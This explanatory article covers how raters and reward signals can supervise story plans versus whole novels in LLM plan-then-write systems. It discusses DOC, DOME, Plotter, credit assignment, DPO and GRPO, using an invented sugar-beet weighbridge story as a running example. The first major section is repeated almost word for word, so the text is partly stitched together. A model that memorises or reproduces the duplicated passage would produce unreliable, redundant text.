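# Supervising outlines and plans in long-story generation

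## What can be rated: premises, outlines, chapters and whole books

Long-story generation means using language models to write fiction, from roughly ten thousand words up to the length of a novel. In many systems, the model first writes a short statement of the story, then an ordered account of the events, then instructions for each chapter, and finally the chapters. Everything written before the chapters is called the plan, and a system that works in this order is called a plan-then-write system.

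A person can read and judge a plan in minutes, while a finished novel takes hours. Developers who want their models to write better novels therefore have to decide how to use their readers' time. They can collect plan ratings (judgements of a plan by someone who has not read the prose) or book ratings (judgements of the finished text). The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts.

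In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), a model planning a 100,000-word novel writes a premise of about 300 words, then a synopsis, then a division into a few acts, and finally a list of forty chapters, each with a title, a description and a target word count. The list stays fixed while the model writes the chapters one by one. Other systems divide these levels differently. In *STORYTELLER* (2025), the premise covers only era, setting and society, and the plot first appears in the synopsis. In *Incipit* (2026), a tool for human writers, the top level already includes the central conflict, the characters, the tone and the themes. Below, a premise gives the situation, the characters and the conflict, an outline gives the events in order, and a chapter plan gives what happens in one chapter, to whom, and how long the chapter should be.

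### One story at four stages

An invented story shows what a rater has to go on at each stage. Its premise is two sentences long:

> Dana Kosel runs the weighbridge at a sugar-beet factory, which pays its farmers by the ton. In the last harvest before the factory closes, she finds that the scale has read two per cent light for eleven years, and that her husband Milan, who calibrates it, has known all along.

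A rater can say whether this situation is fresh, and whether the conflict has anywhere to go. It does seem to, since Dana owes something to the farmers and something to Milan. But the rater has no idea what she will do, and a great many books fit these two sentences, most of them bad. The outline removes some of that freedom:

1. A farmer, Pinter, complains that his trailer weighed 400 kilos more on the scale at the grain store.
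2. Dana tests the weighbridge with a load of known weight and finds that he is right.
3. She goes through the calibration book. Milan has signed every certificate for eleven years.
4. She says nothing to him and starts to write the true weights on the tickets by hand.
5. The manager notices that the factory is paying for more beet than its sugar accounts for, and asks Milan to find the fault.
6. Milan works out that the fault is Dana. He tells her that honest weights would have closed the factory ten years ago.
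7. Pinter, who is about to lose his farm, asks Dana to testify.
8. She learns that a claim for back pay would swallow the redundancy money of two hundred workers.
9. On the last day of the harvest she leaves the calibration book open on the counter where the drivers sign.
10. The farmers read it one after another as they queue. Milan comes to sign the final certificate and writes in the true figure.

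Now a rater can follow causes. Dana's tickets in line 4 lead to the manager's suspicion in line 5, which leads to the confrontation in line 6. The rater can also see the stakes, because line 6 changes the consequences of honesty, and the shape of the ending, which leaves the last act to Milan. A careful rater will also notice that nothing explains why no farmer tried another scale in eleven years. Adding a clause to say that the grain store opened this summer fixes this. In a finished book, the same fix might require changes to several chapters. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) also notes that in systems that work in stages, logical inconsistencies in early steps often carry through to everything after them. A program can catch a few such faults without a rater. *Incipit* can check that each event a chapter refers to exists in the list of events, but it has no comparable check for a field like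 "theme".

The ten lines leave out voice, dialogue and the quality of the sentences. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, explain the terms that scholars of narrative use for this distinction. The *fabula* is the chronological sequence of events, and the *discourse* is the telling, including its voice, style, point of view and order. An outline is nearly all fabula, though it can also set the order of telling, since the same events could open on the last day of the harvest and work backwards.

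A chapter plan comes closer to the page:

> Chapter 4, "Tickets" (2,500 words), takes place during a night shift in the second week of the harvest. Pinter's trailer comes in, and for the first time Dana writes down the true weight instead of the one on the display. She has to do it in front of Milan, who has brought her soup. He gives no sign of having seen. The chapter ends when he squares up the pile of tickets and says good night.

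From this a rater can tell that the chapter does the job of line 4, that it puts two people in a small room with a secret, and that the closing gesture could mean two things. Whether a reader will feel any tension depends on the writing. Wan and Chen remind their model that "The outline is a plan, not prose" and ask it to add dialogue, sensory detail and inner experience, which is a fair list of what the rater of a plan has to do without. The chapter might open like this:

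> The soup was beetroot. Milan thought this was funny every year. He stood the flask on the sill, where it fogged the window. Dana wiped a hole with her sleeve and watched Pinter's trailer roll on to the plate and settle. The display stopped at 19,600. She wrote down 20,000 and resented how easily her hand did it. "Good beet," said Milan. "Wet," said Dana.

The opening could also read, "Dana's heart pounded as she wrote down the number, knowing that nothing would ever be the same again." Both openings carry out the plan and have the same plan adherence, which is the degree to which the prose does what the plan asks. A developer could not have predicted from any rating of the outline or the chapter plan which opening the model would write.

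A rater who reads only this opening, by contrast, will miss problems that appear later in the book. The soup joke may come back nine times, or Pinter's trailer may change colour by chapter 9. Wan and Chen describe two 100,000-word stories that two of the methods they compared produced from the same outline, about a videotape that implants false memories in people born after 1990. In one version, a Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961 in chapter 13 and 1963 in chapter 38, and an LLM judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters. In the other version it reported 10. Wan and Chen chose the case as an illustration, so the size of the gap means little, but any rating of the outline would have been the same for both books.

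Raters of prose often score several qualities separately. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) scores six from 1 to 5: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. A rater could judge relevance, much of coherence and some of complexity from Dana's outline. Surprise is harder to judge, because the outline plainly states the turn in line 6 and the rater has to imagine reaching it without warning. Empathy and engagement depend mostly on how the story is told.

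These qualities do not always improve together. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) counts editorial notes on the story, chapter and sentence levels, with fewer notes being better. On 20-page stories, a system called Magnet received fewer story-level notes than its rival StoryBox (16.5 against 28.9) but more sentence-level notes (19.3 against 11.7). I would not give much weight to the story-level difference, because the two systems' rubric scores for story in the same paper are close (86.2 and 84.4 out of 100).

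## What can be rated: premises, outlines, chapters and whole books

Long-story generation is the use of language models to write fiction of roughly ten thousand words or more, up to the length of a novel. In many systems, the model first writes a short statement of the story, then an ordered account of the events, then instructions for each chapter, and finally the chapters. Everything written before the chapters is the plan, and a system that works in this order is a plan-then-write system.

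A person can read and judge a plan in minutes, while a finished novel takes hours. Developers who want their models to write better novels therefore have to decide whether to use their readers' time to collect plan ratings (judgements of a plan by someone who has not read the prose) or book ratings (judgements of the finished text). The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare texts.

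*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a model that plans a 100,000-word novel in stages. It writes a premise of about 300 words, then a synopsis, then a division into a few acts, and finally a list of forty chapters, each with a title, a description and a target word count. That list stays fixed while the model writes the chapters one by one. Other systems put different information at the top level. In *STORYTELLER* (2025), the premise covers only era, setting and society, and the synopsis introduces the plot. In *Incipit* (2026), a tool for human writers, the top level already includes the central conflict, characters, tone and themes. Below, "premise" means the situation, characters and conflict, "outline" means the events in order, and "chapter plan" means what happens in one chapter, to whom and at what length.

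### One story at four stages

An invented story shows what a rater has to go on at each stage. Its premise is two sentences long:

> Dana Kosel runs the weighbridge at a sugar-beet factory, which pays its farmers by the ton. In the last harvest before the factory closes, she finds that the scale has read two per cent light for eleven years, and that her husband Milan, who calibrates it, has known all along.

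A rater can say whether this situation is fresh, and whether the conflict has anywhere to go. It does seem to, since Dana owes something to the farmers and something to Milan. But the rater has no idea what she will do, and a great many books fit these two sentences, most of them bad. The outline removes some of that freedom:

1. A farmer, Pinter, complains that his trailer weighed 400 kilos more on the scale at the grain store.
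2. Dana tests the weighbridge with a load of known weight and finds that he is right.
3. She goes through the calibration book. Milan has signed every certificate for eleven years.
4. She says nothing to him and starts to write the true weights on the tickets by hand.
5. The manager notices that the factory is paying for more beet than its sugar accounts for, and asks Milan to find the fault.
6. Milan works out that the fault is Dana. He tells her that honest weights would have closed the factory ten years ago.
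7. Pinter, who is about to lose his farm, asks Dana to testify.
8. She learns that a claim for back pay would swallow the redundancy money of two hundred workers.
9. On the last day of the harvest she leaves the calibration book open on the counter where the drivers sign.
10. The farmers read it one after another as they queue. Milan comes to sign the final certificate and writes in the true figure.

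A rater can now follow causes. Dana's tickets in line 4 produce the manager's suspicion in line 5, which leads to the confrontation in line 6. The rater can also see the stakes, because line 6 changes the consequences of honesty, and the shape of the ending, in which the last act falls to Milan. A careful rater will also notice that the outline doesn't explain why no farmer tried another scale in eleven years. Adding a clause to say that the grain store opened this summer fixes this. In a finished book, the same fix might require changes to several chapters. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that in systems that work in stages, logical inconsistencies in early steps often carry through to later ones. A program can catch a few such faults without a rater. *Incipit*, for example, can check a chapter's references to story events against the list of events, but it can't check a free-form field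 like "theme".

The ten lines leave out voice, dialogue and the quality of the sentences. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) explains for computer scientists the terms that narrative scholars use for this distinction. The *fabula* is the chronological sequence of events, and the *discourse* is the telling, with its voice, style, point of view and order. An outline is nearly all fabula, but it can also fix the order of telling, which is part of the discourse. For example, it could have the story open on the last day of the harvest and work backwards through the same events.

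A chapter plan comes closer to the page:

> Chapter 4, "Tickets" (2,500 words). Pinter's trailer comes in during a night shift in the second week of the harvest, and for the first time Dana writes down the true weight instead of the one on the display. She has to do it in front of Milan, who has brought her soup. He gives no sign of having seen. The chapter ends when he squares up the pile of tickets and says good night.

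From this a rater can tell that the chapter does the job of line 4, that it puts two people in a small room with a secret, and that the closing gesture could mean two things. Whether a reader will feel any tension depends on the writing. Wan and Chen remind their model that "The outline is a plan, not prose" and ask it to add dialogue, sensory detail and inner experience, which is a fair list of what the rater of a plan has to do without. The chapter might open like this:

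> The soup was beetroot. Milan thought this was funny every year. He stood the flask on the sill, where it fogged the window, and Dana wiped a hole with her sleeve and watched Pinter's trailer roll on to the plate and settle. The display stopped at 19,600. She wrote down 20,000. Her hand did it easily, and she held that against it. "Good beet," said Milan. "Wet," said Dana.

The opening could also read, "Dana's heart pounded as she wrote down the number, knowing that nothing would ever be the same again." Both openings carry out the plan and have the same plan adherence, the degree to which the prose does what the plan asks. A developer could not have predicted from any rating of the outline or the chapter plan which opening the model would write.

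A rater who reads only this opening misses anything that shows only over many chapters. For example, the soup joke may come back nine times, or Pinter's trailer may change colour by chapter 9. Wan and Chen describe two methods that each wrote a 100,000-word story from the same outline, about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990. In one story, Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961 in chapter 13, but it is 1963 by chapter 38. An LLM judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters of that story and 10 in those of the other. Wan and Chen chose the case as an illustration, so the size of the gap means little, but any rating of the outline would have been the same for both stories.

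Raters of prose often score several qualities separately. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) uses six, each on a scale from 1 to 5: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. A rater could judge relevance, much of coherence and some of complexity from Dana's outline. Surprise is harder to judge, because line 6 of the outline gives away the turn in a flat sentence and the rater has to imagine reading it without warning. Empathy and engagement depend mostly on how the story is told.

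A system that produces better plots does not always produce better sentences. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) counts editorial notes on the story, chapter and sentence levels, where fewer notes are better. On 20-page stories, the Magnet system received 16.5 story-level notes and StoryBox received 28.9, but Magnet received more sentence-level notes (19.3 against 11.7). The story-level gap is somewhat doubtful, because the paper's rubric scores for the two systems at that level are similar (86.2 and 84.4).

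### Slow and sparse feedback

Feedback on a novel is slow because somebody has to read it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that OpenAI trained to summarise whole novels. Having raters read each book first would have made every data point over fifty times as expensive, so the researchers cut the books into passages and asked people to compare summaries of the passages, and later summaries of those summaries.

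The feedback is also sparse. Suppose a reader finishes Dana's story and gives it 6 out of 10. The model made thousands of choices in writing it, from the hole in the plot to the word "wet", and the single score doesn't show which of them lost the four points. This is the problem of credit assignment, which *GraphHCA* (2026) describes as attributing a final outcome to the individual decisions behind it.

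A whole-book rating without comments gives very little information about any one choice in the book. If forty chapters contribute equally and independently to the rating, and the reader never errs, each chapter accounts for one fortieth of the variance in ratings. The correlation between the quality of any one chapter and the rating is then 1/√40, or about 0.16. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a correlation of that size takes around three hundred rated books. With a thousand equal, independent choices in place of forty chapters, the correlation drops to 0.03 and the number of books rises to nearly eight thousand. Real choices are neither equal nor independent, and comments added to the rating help a great deal.

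People who train AI agents on long tasks have the same problem. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, a single reward at the end grows sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that researchers have tested their methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, and that the problem remains largely unsolved where the final reward is uncertain or subjective. Novels take more steps than this, and the only rating at the end is an opinion. Wan and Chen's system, using GPT-5.6 Luna, made an average of 154 model calls to write a 100,000-word story.

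### Supervising the outcome or the process

Outcome-based supervision gives feedback only on the final product, while process-based supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) drew this distinction for language models that solve school mathematics, and counted the final answer as one of the steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a formal version. If a task has H steps and step h earns the reward r_h, process supervision reveals every r_h, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum.

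Rating Dana's finished book is outcome-based, while rating her outline or the plan for chapter 4 is process-based. Rating the prose of chapter 4 is somewhere in between, because the chapter is both a step towards the book and part of it.

The terms come from mathematics, where a step can be objectively wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step that contained a falsehood or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. No line of Dana's outline is wrong in that sense. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. Nobody can look up which is better, as one can look up who is president. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that process supervision clearly beats outcome supervision in mathematics, but because of this difference, the finding cannot be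 assumed to hold for outlines.

Uesato and colleagues also point out that a person can judge a step either directly or by its results. A rater can read Dana's ten-line outline and give an opinion, or let the model write the chapters, grade those, and assign the grade to the outline. The second score is not a plan rating in the sense used here, because someone had to read the chapters to produce it.

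### What developers do with a rating

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The model writes, say, eight outlines of Dana's story, a rater scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't train the model. Lambert notes that extra candidates help only if the scores can separate good ones from bad ones.

People have limited time to rate texts, so developers often train a reward model, which predicts the rating a text would get. The training data are usually pairs, because people find it easier to choose between two outlines than to score either one. The standard method gives each text a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The reward model can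 then pick the best of eight or eight thousand outlines, or supply the reward for training another model. Unlike a reward model that scores whole answers, a process reward model, as Lambert defines it, scores each step of the reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023 according to *LRHP* (2024), uses the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares how much the log-probability of each text in a pair has changed since training began, and widens the difference in favour of the text the rater preferred. If raters keep choosing outlines in which one event causes the next, the model becomes more likely to write such outlines.

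Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce text that receives higher rewards. The model writes several samples for one prompt, and GRPO compares each sample's reward with the group's average, usually in units of the group's standard deviation. Wan and Chen tried it on single chapters, in groups of eight. A chapter that misses its target length by more than 20 per cent gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, half the reward comes from the average of two scores, for consistency with earlier chapters and for writing quality, and half from a score for how faithfully the model updated its notes on the story. LLM judges give all three scores. For example, a chapter that scores 0.8 for consistency, 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for its notes gets a reward of 0.80. If the eight versions average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, this one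 is two standard deviations above the average, and training makes similar writing more likely.

GRPO does away with the critic, a second network that older methods train to predict how much reward to expect, but a person or program still has to score every sample. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) can therefore mislead when it describes GRPO as eliminating the need to train a reward model. In its basic form, GRPO also gives every word of a sample the same credit, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) names credit assignment as a weakness of the method. If the sample is a whole novel, a good joke and a weak chapter get the same credit.

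### Two questions

Rating a plan probably takes less time and money than rating a book, mostly because a plan is quicker to read. However, a plan may need several raters before its score is stable, which would reduce the savings.

A plan rating can be better than a book rating in two senses. The first is that it gives more information about the book per hour spent rating. This depends on the rating's validity, which is the correlation between a plan's rating and the true quality of the book that the model writes from it. A rating with zero validity is worthless even if it takes only five minutes. The second is that training on plan ratings produces a better writer than training on book ratings.

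Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Plan ratings might predict the quality of the book only weakly and still work well for training, because the feedback applies directly to a ten-line outline and one mark does not have to be divided among 100,000 words. Ratings that predict the book well could also train a model badly. Wu and colleagues warn that easier measures usually fit the real goal less well, and that optimising them can have unintended consequences. For instance, raters may like twists in outlines, and a model trained on their ratings for long enough could put one in every line. A model that gets ratings only for outlines also gets no feedback on the text written from them, so however good Dana's outline becomes, the ratings cannot teach the model that her heart should not have pounded.

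## How plan-then-write systems build a plan and write from it

The first plan-then-write systems planned very little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, trace the approach to Fan and colleagues, whose 2018 system generated a premise and then a story based on it. Yao and colleagues' Plan-and-Write (2019) then split the work into planning and writing stages. These stories were short. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) report in *DOC* that their own stories averaged 3,500 words, about ten times as long as those in most earlier work.

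Re3, a system from 2022, writes stories of over 2,000 words from a plan consisting of a setting, a list of characters and a three-point outline. A language model writes the story one passage at a time. Each prompt contains the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of the story so far and the last passage word for word. The model produces several continuations, and Re3 keeps the one that scores best for relevance to the outline and coherence with the preceding text, which is a small-scale form of best-of-n selection.

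Re3's three-sentence outline leaves the model to improvise almost the whole plot, and many of the resulting stories omit parts of even that outline. DOC (Detailed Outline Control) addresses both weaknesses with a much longer outline and a stronger method for making the prose follow it.

### DOC: an outline that grows as a tree

DOC treats the outline as a tree. The root is the story as a whole, the first level is a short outline, and each level below splits an event into smaller events. Dana Kosel's story could start from these three:

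1. Dana discovers that the weighbridge reads light and that Milan has always known.
2. She writes the true weights on the tickets, and Milan finds out.
3. She lets the farmers see the calibration book, and Milan signs for the true figure.

The system expands the tree breadth first, so it splits all three events before it splits any of the results. By the time it works out the small steps of Dana's discovery, it already has a rough sequence for the ending.

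To add one event to the tree, DOC goes through four steps:

1. A language model (InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3) receives the headings above the gap and the events already under those headings, including later ones. It proposes several events to fill the gap.
2. A program discards candidates that are badly formed, shorter than 3 tokens or longer than 50. It also discards those that repeat an event elsewhere in the tree, which it detects from shared words and from a model that recognises when one sentence implies another. A candidate may overlap with its own heading, because it is part of that event.
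3. If the new event is the first under its heading, DOC keeps the candidate closest in meaning to the heading. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that best fits that position in the story, according to a separate ordering model.
4. The language model adds a setting and up to five characters.

The language model ends each list of events, usually after two or three, and the developer chooses the depth at which the process ends. Yang and colleagues used three levels. If no candidate passes the filters, DOC leaves the heading as it is.

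Suppose DOC's outline already has "Dana writes the true weights on the tickets by hand" under the second heading, and the model proposes three events to follow it. "Dana puts the correct weights on the tickets" should fail the repetition check. "Milan signs the final certificate" is a good event in the wrong place, so the ordering model should give it a low score. That leaves "The manager notices that the factory is paying for too much beet" as the remaining candidate.

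To train the ordering model, Yang and colleagues had InstructGPT write 1,000 very short stories, then moved single sentences to the wrong place. The model learned to identify the misplaced sentences. Together with the other filters, it in effect rates plans automatically, but only on form, repetition, relevance and order, not on whether events are interesting.

A tree that starts with three events and splits each into two or three smaller ones, then splits those the same way, ends in 12 to 27 small events. In a 3,500-word story, each of these gets an average of 130 to 290 words.

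### Holding the prose to the outline

DOC also steers the language model while it writes. A small second model, the controller, estimates the probability that the passage so far matches the current outline event. For each possible next word, the system combines this estimate with the language model's own probability:

score = log p(word) + λ × log p(match, if this word comes next)

The number λ sets the strength of control. For example, if the event is "Pinter asks Dana to testify", the language model might give the word "beet" a probability of 0.20 and "court" 0.05, while the controller might estimate the chance of a match with the event at 0.3 after "beet" and 0.9 after "court". With λ at 0, "beet" is four times as likely as "court". With λ at 1, "beet" still leads, with a score of 0.060 to 0.045. With λ at 2, "court" leads by 0.041 to 0.018.

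DOC starts each event with the control strength λ at 0 and raises it with each new passage. When automatic scores for relevance and coherence pass a threshold, it moves on to the next event. DOC starts λ at 0 because Yang and colleagues saw that strong control from the start made the prose narrow and repetitive.

To train the controller, the researchers collected passages with matching summaries and made false pairs by matching passages with summaries of other parts of the same story. A controller trained only on these pairs would not stop a passage from drifting off topic after a relevant start. So they also made passages that began with the right text and switched to text from elsewhere in the story, and trained the controller to mark these as mismatches from the switch onwards.

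### DOC against Re3

In the comparison with Re3, both systems worked from the same settings, characters and top-level outlines, and both wrote with OPT-175B, a large open model of the time. The annotators compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from 20 stories, with each pair covering the same top-level event. They could credit a quality to either passage, both or neither.

| Quality | Re3 | DOC |
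|---|---|---|
| Coherent plot | 45.1% | 67.6% |
| Relevant to the outline | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Interesting | 39.4% | 60.1% |

The top-level outline was the same, so the gap must come from the extra detail in DOC's outline, the control of the prose, or the smaller changes to the drafting. Yang and colleagues removed DOC's two main parts, the detailed outline and the controller, one at a time in a test on ten stories. Relevance fell from 64.7 to 41.2 per cent without the detailed outline, and from 73.5 to 52.0 per cent without the controller. The differences in coherence and interest were too small to be conclusive with only ten stories.

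The DOC experiments limited the models to 1,024 tokens of context, or roughly 750 words, so the models could see only a fraction of their own stories and had to rely on the outline for the rest. Current models can read an entire short story at once, so some of DOC's advantage may have disappeared. The annotators also read passages rather than whole stories, so they could not judge whether an ending followed through on what the beginning set up.

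Even with the controller, the prose left out much of the plan. Annotators found 58.5 per cent of the smallest outline events in their own passages or the passages on either side, compared with 37.8 per cent without the controller. Yang and colleagues attribute the omissions partly to the outline, because some events were too vague to carry out or made no sense at that point in the story.

### A frozen outline for 100,000 words

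Wan and Chen use a simpler planner than DOC's to plan books almost thirty times as long as DOC's stories. The planner generates each stage once, from the original prompt and the previous stage.

The premise covers the whole arc, so it reveals more than the two-sentence premise of Dana's story. The synopsis adds the characters' motives, the places and the turning points. There are typically three to six acts, each described in two to four sentences. For stories of 10,000 words, the planner skips the synopsis and acts and writes the list of chapters directly from the premise.

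The planner aims for 10 chapters for a 10,000-word book, 15 for 20,000 words, 25 for 50,000 and 40 for 100,000, so the average chapter grows from 1,000 to 2,500 words. The model receives the full, fixed chapter list each time it writes a chapter, and a program rejects any chapter that misses its target length by more than 20 per cent. Unlike DOC, the system has no controller that steers the choice of each word towards the plan.

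A frozen outline says nothing about details that the model makes up along the way, such as the year in which a character was born. The model therefore needs some memory of the earlier chapters, and Wan and Chen compared two kinds. With a rolling summary, it rewrites a summary of the whole story after every chapter. With state tracking, which is their own method, it keeps separate entries for each character's current situation, for past events, and for promises that the story has yet to keep, such as a planted clue. It can also search and reread earlier chapters. (SuperWriter, another system from 2026, feeds all the earlier text back into the model.)

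Both methods wrote from the same frozen outlines, so a difference between their scores comes from the writing stage:

| Model | Length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words: rolling summary | Contradictions per 10,000 words: state tracking | Writing quality (1–10): rolling summary | Writing quality (1–10): state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.95 | 9.00 |
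| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 8.96 | 9.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.23 | 9.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.06 | 9.24 |

At 100,000 words, state tracking did better on both measures with both models, and the differences were statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it removed about 40% of contradictions.

The quality scores need more caution because they all fall between 8.9 and 9.3 on a ten-point scale. Either the books are all excellent, or the judge's scores are too high across the board to distinguish between them.

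That judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an LLM from the same family as one of the two models that wrote the stories, and no person rated them. To rate writing quality, it drew up five criteria for each prompt and scored the story on each. To report a contradiction, it had to quote both conflicting passages. When Wan and Chen first had it search whole books by an earlier version of their system, it reported 3.7 contradictions in 20,000 words and only 9.3 in 100,000, apparently because it could not list everything it might have found in such a long text. They therefore asked it to report only the contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the rest of the book as evidence.

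Wan and Chen then tested the judge on 120 contradictions they had planted, some between statements 100,000 words apart. It reported all of them, but it also flagged a quarter of the harmless pairs of statements as contradictions of the type under test. It listed each planted contradiction under about four headings on average, so the counts in the table are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how many mistakes a book contains.

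The same study gives some idea of how much a plan contributes to a shorter story. Wan and Chen also had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 10,000-word stories in a single call, with no separate outline. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.23 for writing quality, the same as with an outline and a rolling summary. Both models reason before they answer, so they may still have made a plan that nobody saw. The models had more trouble with length when they wrote without a separate outline. Only 74 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts, and 21 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, came within 20 per cent of the target.

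### Mistakes in the plan

A frozen outline preserves the early inconsistencies that *Planning Beyond Text* warns about, and the paper adds that a rigid outline leaves little room for complicated revisions. Yang and colleagues had seen that occasional errors in DOC's detailed outline led to further errors in the draft. If Dana's outline had Milan confess in line 3, the confrontation in line 6 would make no sense, but a model that followed the outline faithfully would still write both scenes.

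Plotter, the system in *Planning Beyond Text*, revises the outline before writing any prose. It stores the plan as two graphs. In the first, the nodes are events and the links mark causes, foreshadowing or suspense. The second records the characters and their relationships. Three LLM critics look in turn for problems with theme, character and plot, and an editor makes small changes, such as adding or rewriting an event.

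A program then checks each change and rejects it if it breaks either of two rules. No event may cause itself through a chain of other events, and every event must lie on a path from the beginning of the story to its end. By default, the cycle runs up to three times.

In one example, the character Elias went straight from defeat to leading the counter-attack. The character critic flagged a weak motive, and the editor added a scene in which Elias turns his guilt over some missing people into resolve. His leadership still seemed unearned, which the plot critic classes as a "discontinuity", so the editor added three more events, in which Elias accepts that he was arrogant, makes up with his partner and finds a way to mobilise the crowd. Making the same repair in a finished script of about 10,000 words would have required fitting four new scenes around existing dialogue.

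This revision seems to improve the result. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full system won over 80 per cent of comparisons against a version without the revision cycle. GPT-4.1's judgments agreed well with those of human raters (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

However, the size of a system's lead in the plan did not reliably predict the size of its lead in the script. With GPT-4.1 writing for 50 premises, the judge preferred the narrative of Plotter's storyline to that of DOC's in 62 per cent of cases, and the narrative of its script in 92 per cent. Against a simple plan-and-write baseline, the figures were 94 per cent for the storyline and 72 per cent for the script. Plotter also writes its scenes differently from the other systems, so the script comparisons reflect differences in scene writing as well as in planning.

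### Outlines that take shape during the writing

Revising the plan before writing cannot help with ideas that arise during writing. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mystery novelist who discovers an unexpected plot element mid-chapter. She has to look up the forensics, check the idea against the rest of the plot and work it into the scene. A system with a fixed outline has no step for doing this.

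DOME, the system of Wang and colleagues, deals with the problem by leaving the details until later. It begins with a rough outline in five parts: exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. Before writing each part, it looks up what the story has established so far and expands that part into three detailed events. It writes these one by one and records the new facts, each with its chapter number. In Dana's story, the model would write the quarrel with Milan before planning how the farmers come to see the calibration book. DOME adds detail to the five parts but does not revise them.

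Human judges ranked DOME above both DOC and Re3 on stories from 20 premises. For plot coherence, its average rank among five methods was 1.44, compared with 2.43 for DOC and 2.53 for Re3. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced DOME's changing outline with a fixed one, and its coherence rank worsened from 1.40 to 2.36.

The experiment cannot separate the benefit of planning late from the benefit of a longer and fuller story. The fixed-outline stories averaged 1,472 words, while DOME's averaged 7,114. The fixed outline also lacked the five-part structure, which counts directly toward the judges' completeness score.

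Wan and Chen's study points the other way, though it is no fairer a test. At 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME scored 4.9 for writing quality, while the rolling summary with its frozen outline scored 8.9. But DOME ran on only 20 of the 100 prompts and used its own outlines and memory, and its competitors had adapted it. Neither study varied the timing of the plan while keeping the rest of the system the same.

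Xiong and colleagues go further than DOME with a method called heterogeneous recursive planning, in which outlining is one of the tasks that make up the writing. Every task is one of three types: retrieval finds information, reasoning decides something, and composition produces text. The system starts with a single composition task, to write the story, and repeats these steps:

1. It finds the tasks that are ready, meaning that everything they depend on is complete, and picks the one closest to the original task.
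2. If that task is small enough, the system carries it out. If not, it splits the task into smaller ones of stated types.
3. It updates the list of tasks that are ready, and starts again.

For Dana's story, the system might split the original task into deciding what Milan knows, writing the discovery, and writing the rest. It could finish the discovery scene before dividing "the rest" any further, then plan the ending around what the scene contained. Xiong and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on all their automatic measures, for both fiction and technical reports. They compared whole systems, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from planning during the writing.

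### What an approval at the start covers

The timing of the plan matters to anyone who wants to supervise it instead of the book. If a rater approves an outline before the model writes the book, the approval covers only what the outline settled.

Wan and Chen's frozen outline contains as large a share of the plot as an outline will, but it is still far from complete. They instruct the model to note a past event only if the outline doesn't already state it and it may affect the later plot. By the end of a 100,000-word book, the notes held an average of 158 such events with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 123 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each chapter therefore added three or four events that may affect the plot and that no rater could have seen in the outline. For one novel of 110,700 words, the complete notes came to 18,500 words.

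With DOME, the rater would see five rough parts at the start, and the fifteen detailed events would come later. The rater's approval would cover Dana exposing the scale, for example, but perhaps not whether she testifies for Pinter. With heterogeneous recursive planning, the rater may have only the assignment to approve on Monday. If a system can rewrite its outline as well as extend it, the model may later remove the scene that persuaded the rater to approve the outline.

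Changing the plan halfway through writing also makes it harder to measure whether plan ratings are valid. The rating applies to the original outline, but the book follows the changed one, so the correlation between the rating and the book's quality may drop even if the rater judged the outline well.

A developer can ask for approval more than once. Yang and colleagues tried something close to this with 20 stories. People wrote a premise and spent up to five minutes editing the top level of the outline. With DOC, they had five more minutes after each of the two deeper levels. With Re3, they spent another ten minutes on the short plan. They said DOC followed their intentions better in 80 per cent of the passages, and Re3 did in 17 per cent. All the editing came before the prose was written, so a person could finish it in one sitting.

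A rater who wanted to approve all of DOME's plan would have to come back for each of the five parts, during a run that in 2024 took about four hours for a 7,000-word story. Plotter's editing method might reduce this work if a system used it during the writing. Each revision is a named operation on particular events, so the rater could check a short list of changes without rereading the whole outline.

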